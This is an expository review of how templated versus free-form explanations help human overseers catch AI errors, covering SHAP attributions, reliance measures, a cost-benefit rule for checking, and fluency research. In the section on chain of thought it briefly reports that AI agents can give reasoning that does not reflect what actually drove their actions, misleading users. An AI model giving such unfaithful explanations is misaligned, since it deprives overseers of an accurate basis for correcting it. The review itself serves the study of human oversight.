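# Templated and free-form explanations for people who oversee AI

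## What the two formats are and how error-catching is measured

When an AI system recommends a decision or carries out a task, it often also explains why it produced that output. The overseer, who must accept, reject or correct the output, needs this explanation most. The explanation can take one of two broad formats. A template has fixed wording with blanks to fill, while a free-form explanation is a passage that a language model, an AI that writes text, composes as it goes. The choice of format matters most when the output is wrong, because an error that the overseer misses takes effect.

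### One loan decision, three explanations

Take an invented case. A bank's model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay a loan of $18,000. Its average estimate across applicants is 70%, and the bank lends to anyone at 50% or above. This applicant comes out at 45%, so the model recommends refusal. Three inputs account for the gap between 70 and 45:

- two missed payments in the past year: −22 points
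- a loan amount of $18,000: −9 points
- an income of $52,000: +6 points

Numbers like these are feature attributions, which show how far each input moved the prediction up or down. SHAP is a common method for computing them, and *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) gives its formula. SHAP compares the prediction with and without a given input, repeats the comparison for every combination of the other inputs, and takes a weighted average. Suppose including the missed payments lowers the estimate by 26 points when no other input is included, by 22 when the loan amount is included, by 20 when income is included, and by 19 when both are. The first and last comparisons are each weighted one third and the middle two one sixth each, which gives an attribution of −22. The starting estimate plus the attributions always equals the prediction, here 70 − 22 − 9 + 6 =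 45. Attributions describe only the model, so a value of −22 doesn't mean that missed payments cause default or that the bank is right to weigh them so heavily.

The bank can now explain the refusal in several ways. In a program-filled template, ordinary code drops the computed values into fixed wording:

> Estimated chance of repayment: 45%. Minimum for approval: 50%. Recommendation: refuse.
> Missed payments in the past year (2) lowered the estimate by 22 points.
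> Loan amount ($18,000) lowered the estimate by 9 points.
> Income ($52,000) raised the estimate by 6 points.

A programmer wrote the wording in advance, and the code supplied the numbers, the order of the lines and the choice between "lowered" and "raised". *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) uses a similar procedure, which computes the SHAP contributions for one case and then puts each feature into words by a set rule.

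A model-filled form keeps the fixed headings but lets a language model write what goes under them:

> Recommendation: Refuse.
> Main reason: Two recent missed payments suggest trouble keeping up with existing debts.
> Other factors: The loan is large for this income.
> In the applicant's favour: Her income.

In a free-form explanation, the language model chooses the content, the order and the wording:

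> The applicant has a steady income, which counts in her favour. However, she missed two payments in the past year, and another $18,000 of debt would put more strain on her finances. On balance, refusal is the safer course.

The two versions written by a language model include details that the bank's model never had. The form mentions "existing debts", and the free text calls the income "steady", though the bank's model received only the amount. The free text also leaves out the 45% and the 50%, so its reader can't see that the case was close. A careful language model could have avoided all of this, but the template's code could not have added "steady" or dropped the threshold. The form is easy to misjudge because its tidy layout looks like a program's output, even though a language model wrote its sentences.

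### What else changes when the format changes

| Property | Program-filled template | Model-filled form | Free-form explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the content | The designer, in advance | The designer picks the headings, the model picks what goes under them | The model |
| Who chooses the wording | The designer | The model | The model |
| Length | Nearly constant | Varies within each field | Varies, unless the designer caps it |
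| Layout | Fixed | Fixed | Usually paragraphs |

A fifth property, interactivity, can go with any of the three. For example, a chat system can answer questions with templated text, and a free-form explanation can appear on a page that doesn't take questions.

An experiment that swaps a template for free text usually changes several of these rows at once, so an effect attributed to the format may have another cause. Length is an obvious possibility. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people gave higher ratings to explanations with more words (a rank correlation of 0.458), so a free-form text may be rated higher simply because it is longer. Lukassen and colleagues guarded against this by capping their model-written explanations at six bullet points and 200 words. Interactivity can also change along with the format. *Improving Human Verification of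 LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compares ordinary written reasoning with three interactive formats, one of them a graph. People found the faulty step more accurately with the graph, but the graph differs from the plain text both in layout and in what the reader can do with it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) likewise changed wording and interactivity together by replacing a rule-based loan assistant with one run by a language model.

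Free-form explanations also differ in what the language model is given. It can receive the computed attributions and be asked only to put them into readable form. The software tool in *EvalxNLP* (2025) does this because its makers wanted to keep the language model from inventing reasons for another model's decision. Alternatively, the language model can be asked to explain the decision without being given the attributions. Both methods produce free text, but only the first gives an overseer numbers to check it against. Feustel, Rach and colleagues used the first method for a fairly clean comparison in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*. They took template answers from real conversations about loans and diabetes risk, gave a language model the same underlying explanation and user question, and told it to add nothing.

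Fluency, meaning how easily a text reads, is separate from format. Code can reliably produce a fluent sentence from a template, such as "Two missed payments in the past year lowered this applicant's estimated chance of repayment by 22 points," while free text can be as clumsy as "The delinquency-related variable exerted downward influence upon the determination." Researchers often compare a stiff template with polished prose. If readers then trust the prose more, the polish may be the reason, since people do take style as evidence. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which users mistook the fluent style of ChatGPT's answers for a sign of accuracy.

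### Chain of thought and faithfulness

Many AI systems do not provide a simple list of three inputs. A language model that reads a whole loan file may instead write out its reasoning step by step, called its chain of thought, before it answers. AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, produce a lot of this text. Overseers often treat it as a free-form explanation, although the model writes it before answering, not afterwards to help a reader.

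Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what actually produced the output. Suppose the bank's system had reacted to the applicant's postcode but gave missed payments as the reason. The explanation would be believable but unfaithful. Chain of thought has this problem too. Mitchell and colleagues list reasoning that does not reflect what drove the action as one of the ways agents mislead their users. Because a false explanation can look reasonable, Feustel and colleagues asked their raters to score plausibility and factual correctness on separate scales.

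A faithful explanation helps an overseer most when the decision is wrong. If the two missed payments belong to another customer with the same name, the template's line about them still faithfully explains the mistaken refusal, and it shows the overseer which record to check. However, the code copies whatever numbers it gets, so the template is only as faithful as the method that computed them. It also cannot report anything its designer left out.

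### Scoring an overseer

Mitchell and colleagues define human oversight as how people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Under the Act, overseers must be able to interpret a system's outputs and to disregard, override or reverse them, and they must stay alert to their own tendency to rely on the system too much. An explanation supports oversight if it helps people respond differently to wrong outputs than to right ones.

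To measure error-catching, most experimenters ask each participant for two decisions. The participant first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice, with or without an explanation, and decides again. The first decision shows what the person would have done without the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used this design.

Two hypothetical loan officers, Ana and Tom, each review the same 20 applications. The AI's advice is right on 12 and wrong on 8.

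| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Ana's cases | Tom's cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 2 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 3 |

Two more patterns are possible, in which the officer first agrees with the AI and then changes course anyway. Neither occurs here.

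Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for such data. Correct switching, which they call relative AI reliance (RAIR), is the share of cases with a wrong first decision and correct AI advice in which the person adopts the advice. Correct resistance, which they call relative self-reliance (RSR), is the share of cases with a correct first decision and wrong AI advice in which the person keeps that decision. Two simpler measures ignore the first decision. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and a false alarm is marking a correct output as wrong.

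| Measure | Ana | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Correct switching (RAIR) | 3 of 4 = 75% | 1 of 4 = 25% |
| Correct resistance (RSR) | 2 of 5 = 40% | 4 of 5 = 80% |
| Overreliance | 6 of 8 = 75% | 4 of 8 = 50% |
| False alarms | 1 of 12 = 8% | 3 of 12 = 25% |
| Final accuracy | 13 of 20 = 65% | 13 of 20 = 65% |

Tom is much better at stopping the AI's mistakes, but he also turns down good advice. No single line of the table is enough to judge an officer, because one who rejected everything would score 100% on correct resistance but zero on correct switching, and would raise a false alarm on every correct output.

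Researchers count overreliance in two ways. They differ on cases like those in the last row of the decisions table, where both the officer and the AI were wrong from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases, arguing that nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or made the same mistake independently. By their method, Ana's overreliance is 3 of 5. The older convention includes these cases and gives 6 of 8. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each method, so two papers can report different rates for the same behaviour.

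### Why accuracy, trust and preference are poor substitutes

Ana and Tom start with the same accuracy and finish with it unchanged, so accuracy alone can't show that the AI's advice had any effect or that the two officers differ. The rate of agreement with the AI is no better a guide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three and a person who follows it two times in three. The pair scores 100% if the person overrides only wrong recommendations, but 33.3% if the person overrides only correct ones.

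The same thing happens with real participants. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged the fat content of meals from photographs, with advice from a simulated AI. The explanation either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients that the AI had recognized. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with the similar meals and 48% of the time with the ingredient list. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, because most of the advice was correct, and on correct advice the ingredient list did slightly better (81% against 78%).

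Of their participants who saw both kinds of explanation, 65% placed more trust in the AI that listed ingredients and 63% preferred it, although it left them worse at catching errors. The preference reversed when the researchers asked a different group to predict the AI's answer instead of judging the meal themselves, with 62% preferring the similar meals. Both explanations had a fixed layout, so the experiment doesn't compare templates with free text, but it gives good reason to doubt any comparison of formats that only asks people which one they like.

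Schemmer and colleagues distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, noting that a customer can distrust a bank adviser and still decide to follow the advice. In their experiment, 199 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and about half of them saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI's output. Highlighting raised correct switching from 30% to 39%, at the edge of statistical significance, and left correct resistance about the same (72% without, 69% with). Reported trust barely changed, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the rise in correct switching.

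Higher ratings do sometimes accompany better performance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with several kinds of AI support. They rated explanations from a language model highest for clarity and trust, and they also recovered best from wrong advice when they had these explanations. Even so, they corrected only 47.5% of the AI's errors, which ratings of clarity and trust don't measure.

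Combined scores can hide the same weakness. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised its overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some researchers instead measure what share of the answers a person judges correct are actually wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) calls this share false trust.

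### Finding the exact mistake

A chain of thought lets an overseer check individual steps as well as accept or reject the conclusion. Suppose a language model reasons about a loan application in four steps: the income is $52,000; the loan of $18,000 is 45% of that; the bank's limit is 40%; therefore refuse. The second step is wrong, since $18,000 is about 35% of $52,000. An overseer who says that the reasoning contains a mistake has detected the error. Marking the second step as wrong is error localization, which means identifying the exact step that contains the error. An overseer who objects to the stated income has raised a false alarm about a correct step, even though the reasoning does contain a mistake.

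Localization is the stricter test because guessing helps less. A random guess answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, but finds the faulty step among four only a quarter of the time. Localization also shows the overseer what to repair. Researchers often record how long people take as well, as a rough gauge of the time and effort needed to check an output using its explanation. Time matters because an overseer with a hundred loan files to clear by the evening has little use for an explanation that takes an hour to study, even if it exposes every error.

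## Theoretical reasons why format could matter

An overseer with a hundred loan files to clear has no time to check whether each explanation reports the model's numbers correctly. A template filled in by a program makes that check unnecessary, because code copies each value into the text. 22 points can't become 12, and "lowered" can't become "raised", unless the programmer made a mistake, which would tend to recur from case to case until somebody noticed it. The text is faithful by construction, meaning that it matches the computed explanation because of how the program builds it. Free-form text has no such guarantee, but it can include information that the template has no field for.

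### What a template guarantees

With SHAP attributions, the overseer can even test the explanation by adding it up. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, required SHAP values to satisfy a property they called local accuracy:

> f(x) = φ₀ + Σφᵢ

Here f(x) is the model's output for case x, φ₀ is the starting estimate, and each φᵢ is the attribution of one input, as in the loan applicant's 45 = 70 − 22 − 9 + 6. If the template prints the starting estimate and every attribution, the overseer or a second program can add them up and compare the total with the stated prediction. If a line is missing or altered, the two usually won't match. The overseer can't check a free-form phrase like "a steady income, which counts in her favour" this way, because it gives no number to add.

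Language models make mistakes when they put such numbers into prose. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested several models on this task, using data that included German Credit, a standard set of loan applications. Every model stated at least 90% of the input values correctly on every dataset, but the models had more trouble saying whether an input had helped or hurt the applicant. In 86% of these direction errors, the model presented something that had helped the applicant as a reason for the adverse decision. German Credit caused the most trouble because some entries, such as a "critical" credit history, sound bad but had counted in the applicant's favour. The language models tended to describe the effect one would expect these entries to have. That is a serious failure for oversight, because an overseer should question a prediction model that rewards a critical credit history.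 A template would print "Critical credit history raised the estimate", so the overseer could easily see the oddity.

Developers can instead let a language model write the explanation and then check it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that extracts each input's rank, direction and value from the prose and compares them with the SHAP table. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026), ordinary code identifies the cause of a fault in equipment data, and a language model only puts the result into words. Of 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed six automatic rules, and a template took over within 10.3 seconds if the language model's server failed. But automatic rules catch only the kinds of errors they were written for, and when the author read 50 of the explanations, only 46 were faithful to the evidence.

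Templates also make cases easier to compare. If missed payments always appear on the same line, an officer can compare two refusals and notice that two missed payments lowered one applicant's score by 22 points and another's by only 4. If one free-form explanation mentions missed payments and the next doesn't, she can't tell whether the prediction model didn't use them or the language model left them out. However, people may stop reading a layout they have seen hundreds of times.

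In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) chose templates for the replies of TalkToModel, an early chat system, because they wanted the replies to be accurate and free of invented information. A user types a question about a prediction model, such as how important body mass index is for patients over 30. A language model translates the question into a small query language, code runs the query, and the program fills a template with the result. Slack and colleagues left replies written by a language model to future work.

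In a test of TalkToModel, a chat system, 45 healthcare workers and 13 machine-learning professionals answered ten questions about a diabetes model, half with TalkToModel and half with a point-and-click dashboard. On the questions they completed, the healthcare workers were right 91.8% of the time with TalkToModel and 66.1% with the dashboard. Both tools showed computed values, so the result favours chat over a dashboard but doesn't show that templates beat free prose. The questions were also about what the model predicted and why, so participants did not have to decide whether to accept a prediction.

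TalkToModel can also give an accurate answer to a question the user didn't ask, because its templates can't correct a wrong query. On three sets of test questions, the best language model produced exactly the right query only 63.5% to 76.8% of the time.

### What exact copying leaves out

A template is faithful to the table of attributions, but the table itself may mislead. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, show this with a tiny model that has two inputs, here called A and B, each either 0 or 1:

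| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. A alone guarantees this, because B makes no difference as long as A is 1. SHAP starts from the average output, 0.75. Learning A first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, a change of 0.25. Learning A after B lowers it from 1.25 to 1, a change of -0.25. These average to 0, which is A's attribution. Learning B first adds 0.5 and learning it second adds nothing, so B's attribution is 0.25. The average output and the two attributions add up exactly to the actual output (0.75 + 0 + 0.25 = 1). A template would copy these values exactly and lead the overseer to check B, which could not have changed the output.

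Here SHAP correctly measures how far each input moves the estimate on average, but an overseer who uses it to decide which record to check will still check the wrong one. Létoffé and colleagues propose an alternative score based on which inputs are enough to determine the output. They compared its ranking of inputs with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset about iris flowers and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the data and the model.

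The person who sets up SHAP must also decide how to estimate what the model would have predicted without knowing an input. If an applicant's income is unknown, they could average the model's predictions over the incomes of all applicants or only those of similar applicants. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that SHAP's uniqueness proof leaves this choice open and that the choice matters. Two analysts can therefore get different attributions for the same refusal. Both sets will add up correctly, and a template will reproduce either one accurately.

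Shortening the list causes a different problem. Suppose the bank switches to a model with eleven inputs. The three largest attributions are still −22, −9 and +6, and the other eight are −5, +5, −4, +4, −3, +3, −2 and +2. The template prints only the top three. The share of the total absolute attribution that the list covers is

> (22 + 9 + 6) ÷ (22 + 9 + 6 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2) = 37 ÷ 65 = 57%

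The explanation omits the other 43%. Because the omitted values happen to cancel, the printed lines still add up to the right prediction, so an overseer who adds them up won't notice the omission. The designer could add a line such as "Eight other inputs: lowered the estimate by 14 points and raised it by 14 points." Printing all eleven inputs would bring coverage to 100%, but the explanation would take longer to read.

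Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, applied a similar calculation to text that a language model wrote about heart-failure patients' risk of dying in hospital. Their version leaves out very small attributions. Across 30 explanations generated from the same patient data, the inputs mentioned in the text accounted for 94.2% of the attribution on average. However, the text gave the correct name, value and direction for only 71.8% of the items it should have covered. Coverage counts any input the text mentions, even if what the text says about it is wrong. That gap shouldn't arise when a template copies in the values.

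### What free text can add

In the earlier example, two missed payments on an applicant's file really belong to another customer with the same name. A language model with access to the whole file might report that the late payments carry a different date of birth, a detail for which few template designers would have provided a blank. Free text can also connect reasons that a template lists separately, for example by explaining that an applicant missed both payments in the month they changed jobs.

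In a published example from Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the system's free-text explanation links a patient's high blood urea and low urine output to a kidney problem associated with heart failure, and low oxygen to fluid in the lungs. With a list of attributions, the reader has to make those links. The free text scored 0.793 out of 1 for how well it helps a clinician make sense of the case, while a text version of the SHAP values scored 0.270. A language model gave these scores, so they don't show that doctors would agree.

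The same project also shows the risk. Code supplied the facts about each patient, and the instructions explained how to read them. In some runs, a smaller language model still wrote that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs the patient had not been given. The larger model was more reliable but still added material it could not have got from its input.

Free text's ability to answer a reader's questions is an advantage mainly when the questions are unusual, because a fixed query language can express most typical ones. Slack and colleagues checked TalkToModel's query language against 31 typical questions that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with AI product designers, and it could express 30 of them.

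When a language model makes the decision itself, there may be no table of attributions to copy, and an overseer may have to rely mainly on the model's own explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that these explanations are informative. In their test, an observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a slightly different question. They count an explanation as faithful if it improves the prediction, and they found that models' explanations of their own answers did improve the predictions.

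There is also evidence on the other side. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) gave a language model 20 small prediction tasks and asked it to state the rule it had used. The predictions broadly fitted the data in ten tasks, but in four of those ten the stated rule did not. An overseer who approved those predictions would have had a plausible but wrong idea of how the model had made them.

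Tests like the one Mayne and colleagues used can also make an explanation look more faithful than it is. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), a language model without explanation tools scored high on faithfulness in a similar test, probably because it could guess from general knowledge how a typical prediction model behaves. Such guesses fail when a model behaves strangely, which is when the overseer most needs a faithful explanation.

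### When checking pays

On a third view, the choice between a template and free text matters less than how easily the overseer can check the output. A simple rule makes this precise. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that a check reveals the error, L the loss that catching it prevents, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the overseer pays c and still suffers the errors that the check misses, which cost p × (1 − d) × L on average. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

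> p × d × L > c

Suppose 5% of a bank's automated decisions are wrong, and the time of an officer who checks explanations costs $1 a minute. Checking a templated explanation takes two minutes and exposes 30% of errors. Checking a free-form explanation takes six minutes, because the officer has to find its factual claims and look each one up, but it exposes 50%. These figures are invented, and a good free-form explanation could easily be quicker to check than a bad template.

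| | Program-filled template | Free-form explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a check if an error costs $200 | 0.05 × 0.30 × $200 = $3 | 0.05 × 0.50 × $200 = $5 |
| Cost of the check | $2 | $6 |
| Net gain at $200 | $1 | −$1 |
| Net gain at $600 | $9 − $2 = $7 | $15 − $6 = $9 |

When an error costs $200, it pays to check the template but not the free text. In 1,000 decisions with 50 errors, officers with templates would catch about 15. Officers with free text would catch none, because the explanation, though more revealing, isn't worth their time to read. At $600 an error, it pays to check both, and free text does better. The two formats do equally well at $400. On these figures, the better format depends on how much an error costs.

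Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, develop this reasoning further. In their model, more effort raises the chance of detecting an error, but with diminishing returns. The value of detecting an error depends on whether the worker can then do the task correctly and how much work redoing it takes. They prove that a tiny difference in how well people spot errors can make them switch abruptly between doing a task themselves, checking the AI's work and accepting it unchecked. A small change in an explanation's reading time could have a similarly large effect on an overseer who is close to switching.

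Huang and colleagues also separate the worker's interests from the institution's. If a wrong decision costs the bank $600 but causes the officer trouble at work equivalent to only $100, checking the template is worth $1.50 to her and checking the free text is worth $2.50. Both amounts are less than the cost of checking, so a rational officer skips the check in either format, even though the bank would want it done.

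The rule doesn't account for false alarms, and it assumes that overseers know p and d. Format may distort their estimates. If smooth prose makes an AI seem more reliable than it is, they will underestimate p and skip worthwhile checks.

### Evidence from mazes

The best-known experiments on this cost-benefit idea predate the current use of language models as explainers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2023) reports five studies with a total of 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. They had help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its explanation showed a path that went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could discover the error.

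One study compared two ways of showing a path through a maze. One group of 170 people saw the path highlighted in the maze, and another 170 read the same kind of path as a list of steps beside the maze ("left, up, right" and so on). Half of each group solved easy and medium mazes, and the other half solved hard ones. People overrelied on the AI more with the written steps. The estimated difference (highlights minus written steps) was −1.63 on medium mazes (95% interval −2.78 to −0.56) and almost the same on hard mazes. These are statistical model coefficients, which do not convert directly into percentage points. In an exploratory analysis, people with written steps did no better than people who saw only the AI's answer.

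Vasconcelos and colleagues reused the highlight group's data from their previous study and recruited the written group afterwards, so they did not randomly assign people to the two groups. Their other results still fit the cost-benefit account. Compared with the AI's answer alone, highlights clearly reduced overreliance only on hard mazes, where they saved people the most work. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as the rule predicts when L goes up.

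This is good evidence that the effort of checking matters, but it does little to show that free-form explanations are worse. A program produced both versions, and a mechanical list of steps is more like a badly designed template than like prose. A template that makes an officer match codes against a separate document could fail in the same way.

### Whether an explanation lets people verify the answer

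Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the recommendation. A highlighted path through a maze is useful because checking the path is much faster than solving the maze. Highlighted words in a film review show what influenced the AI's judgement, but they don't establish whether the review is positive. An AI can also be wrong for a reason that looks sensible.

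To support this, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation enabled verification in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did not do better in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three it seemed to, but showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation had worked as well. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, so the table illustrates their theory more than it tests it. Their standard for success is also demanding, since an overseer may catch many errors without the pair outperforming the AI.

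Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. This weakens the case for templates, because faithfulness by construction only ensures that the text reports the attributions correctly. Most of the 24 unsuccessful explanations were attributions of some kind, while four of the five successful ones were rationales in words. Loan decisions are hard for any format, because nobody can verify today whether an applicant will repay. The officer can only check the facts behind the prediction, such as whose payments were late.

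Attributions can sometimes make checking easier. In randomized experiments reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers looked for defective products and radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays. Some saw only the AI's score, while others also saw a heatmap of the image regions behind it. The heatmap improved performance. It showed people where to look, and they could then judge the spot for themselves. Similarly, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and traced the lack of benefit in one to explanations that contained little the participants didn't already know.

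Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, came closer to testing format itself. They took language models' justifications for answers to maths and factual questions and had another model rewrite them as numbered steps, in simpler language or in a more professional style. They then scored how well raters could tell right answers from wrong ones. The score gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to cases that were easy and hard to judge without a justification. On grade-school maths, all three styles lowered raters' scores, by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the other questions, the effects were small and mixed.

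Adding new information to the rewritten text helped more. Scores on both maths tests rose when the text showed where other attempts at the same problem disagreed, and scores on factual questions rose when it included notes from a stronger model that had checked each claim.

The raters in these comparisons were language models. Zhu and colleagues had checked them against 19 students on 40 maths answers. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. Boredom and time pressure don't affect language models, so if numbered steps mainly save a human reader effort, this test would not detect that benefit. The results still count against the idea that a tidier layout is enough to expose an error.

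*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also suggests that outside evidence is useful. In its user study on fact-checking, explanations did not increase overreliance compared with no explanation, and people often used the evidence to recognize persuasive but misleading explanations. For a loan officer, the equivalent would be a link from the sentence about missed payments to the payment record, which either format could include.

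## Psychology experiments on readable text and belief

The experiments below test how individual features of a text, such as its wording, legibility and length, affect people's judgement. None of them compares a template with free text, but these features tend to change with the format.

### Easy reading and judged truth

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" were true. Half of the statements named well-known cities, half named obscure ones, and some were false. They appeared on a white screen in colours that were either easy to read (blue or red) or harder to read (green, yellow or light blue). The students judged statements true more often when the colour was easy to read.

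The effect was small, with a Cohen's d of 0.13. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With an effect this size, a randomly chosen score from the easy-to-read condition would be higher than one from the other condition only about 54% of the time.

Repetition matters more. Dechêne and colleagues (2010) pooled 70 studies and found that people believe a statement more readily if they have encountered it before (d = 0.49). A template uses the same wording in every case, so its sentences might gain some credibility by becoming familiar. But the effect may not carry over to templates, because the studies repeated whole statements and a template changes the values each time.

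### Long words and clever authors

In a poll of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted that they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, tested whether this works. In the first of his five experiments, he replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives in graduate-school application essays with their longest synonyms from a thesaurus. Readers said whether they would admit the applicant and how sure they were, which gave a score from −7 to 7. In the other experiments, shown below, readers rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7.

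| What made the text harder to read | Participants | Easier version | Harder version | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest synonyms in an application essay | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 | f = 0.12 |
| A more complex translation of Descartes | 39 | 6.5 (author named), 4.7 (unnamed) | 5.6 (author named), 4.0 (unnamed) | f = 0.18 |
| A sociology abstract before simplification | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 | d = 0.44 |
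| A hard-to-read font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 | d = 0.48 |
| A printer low on toner | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 | d = 1.09, reversed |

(Cohen's f is a related measure, equal to half of d when there are two groups of the same size.)

Needless complexity made authors look worse in all three experiments on wording, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Oppenheimer reports the first result as statistically significant, but his figures (F = 2.46, with 2 and 70 degrees of freedom) give a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05. The font result was significant only on a one-sided test.

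The toner experiment had the opposite result. Oppenheimer's explanation is that readers could see why the page was hard to read, tried not to hold it against the author, and overcorrected. Overseers who know that a program wrote a clumsy template might make a similar allowance for it. Readers in all five experiments answered questions about the author, so the results don't show that they believed the simpler texts more.

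### Whether harder text makes readers more careful

If easy reading encourages belief, a designer might consider making explanations harder to read on purpose. The best-known support for this comes from Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre (2007). They gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three maths problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who read the problems in a clear font got 1.90 right on average, while those who read them in a hard-to-read font got 2.45 (d = 0.71). Alter and colleagues suggested that the second group mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems and so thought harder.

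Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering 7,367 people in total. The average score was 1.43 with the clear font and 1.42 with the hard one. The 95% interval for the effect of the hard font ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers to 0.05 more, which all but rules out a useful benefit. Only the original experiment found a significant improvement.

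Meyer and colleagues also traced the original result to a single problem, about machines making widgets. 16 of 20 students solved it in the hard font, compared with 4 of 20 in the clear font. Half solved it in another sample of 300 Princeton students. If the clear-font group had done as well, the original difference would not have been close to significant (p = 0.36).

The pooled data don't support the idea that hard-to-read fonts help only people of high ability. Alter and two colleagues proposed this in reply to an earlier failed replication, reasoning that other people can't solve the problems however long they think. Yale students scored 2.16 with the clear font and 2.09 with the hard one. Meyer and colleagues also looked at 2,145 people who could solve all three problems once they learned that the tempting answers were wrong. Before that hint, this group had scored 2.46 with the clear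 font and 2.45 with the hard one.

The 2007 paper's experiment on logic puzzles did not replicate either. Its 41 participants solved 64% of the moderately difficult puzzles in a hard-to-read font and 42% in an easy-to-read one. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 2,580 people in English-language laboratories and found an effect size (d) of −0.03, compared with about 0.63 in the original. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020) report in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* that hard-to-read fonts made no difference to how well people solved either kind of problem.

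Hard-to-read fonts slowed people down a little, from 50 to 53 seconds in the four experiments that Meyer and colleagues could pool for this comparison. For an overseer, such a font would make a check take longer without making it more likely to reveal an error. Hard-to-read fonts may help people remember what they read, but remembering is a different task from checking.

People still recommend harder-to-read fonts, though the evidence no longer supports the advice. Collins (2025), in *The study that just won't die*, found a new *Harvard Business Review* article recommending such fonts in AI transcription tools so that people would catch more errors. By his count, the 2007 paper had 1,442 citations, while the two main papers reporting failed replications had 349 and 139.

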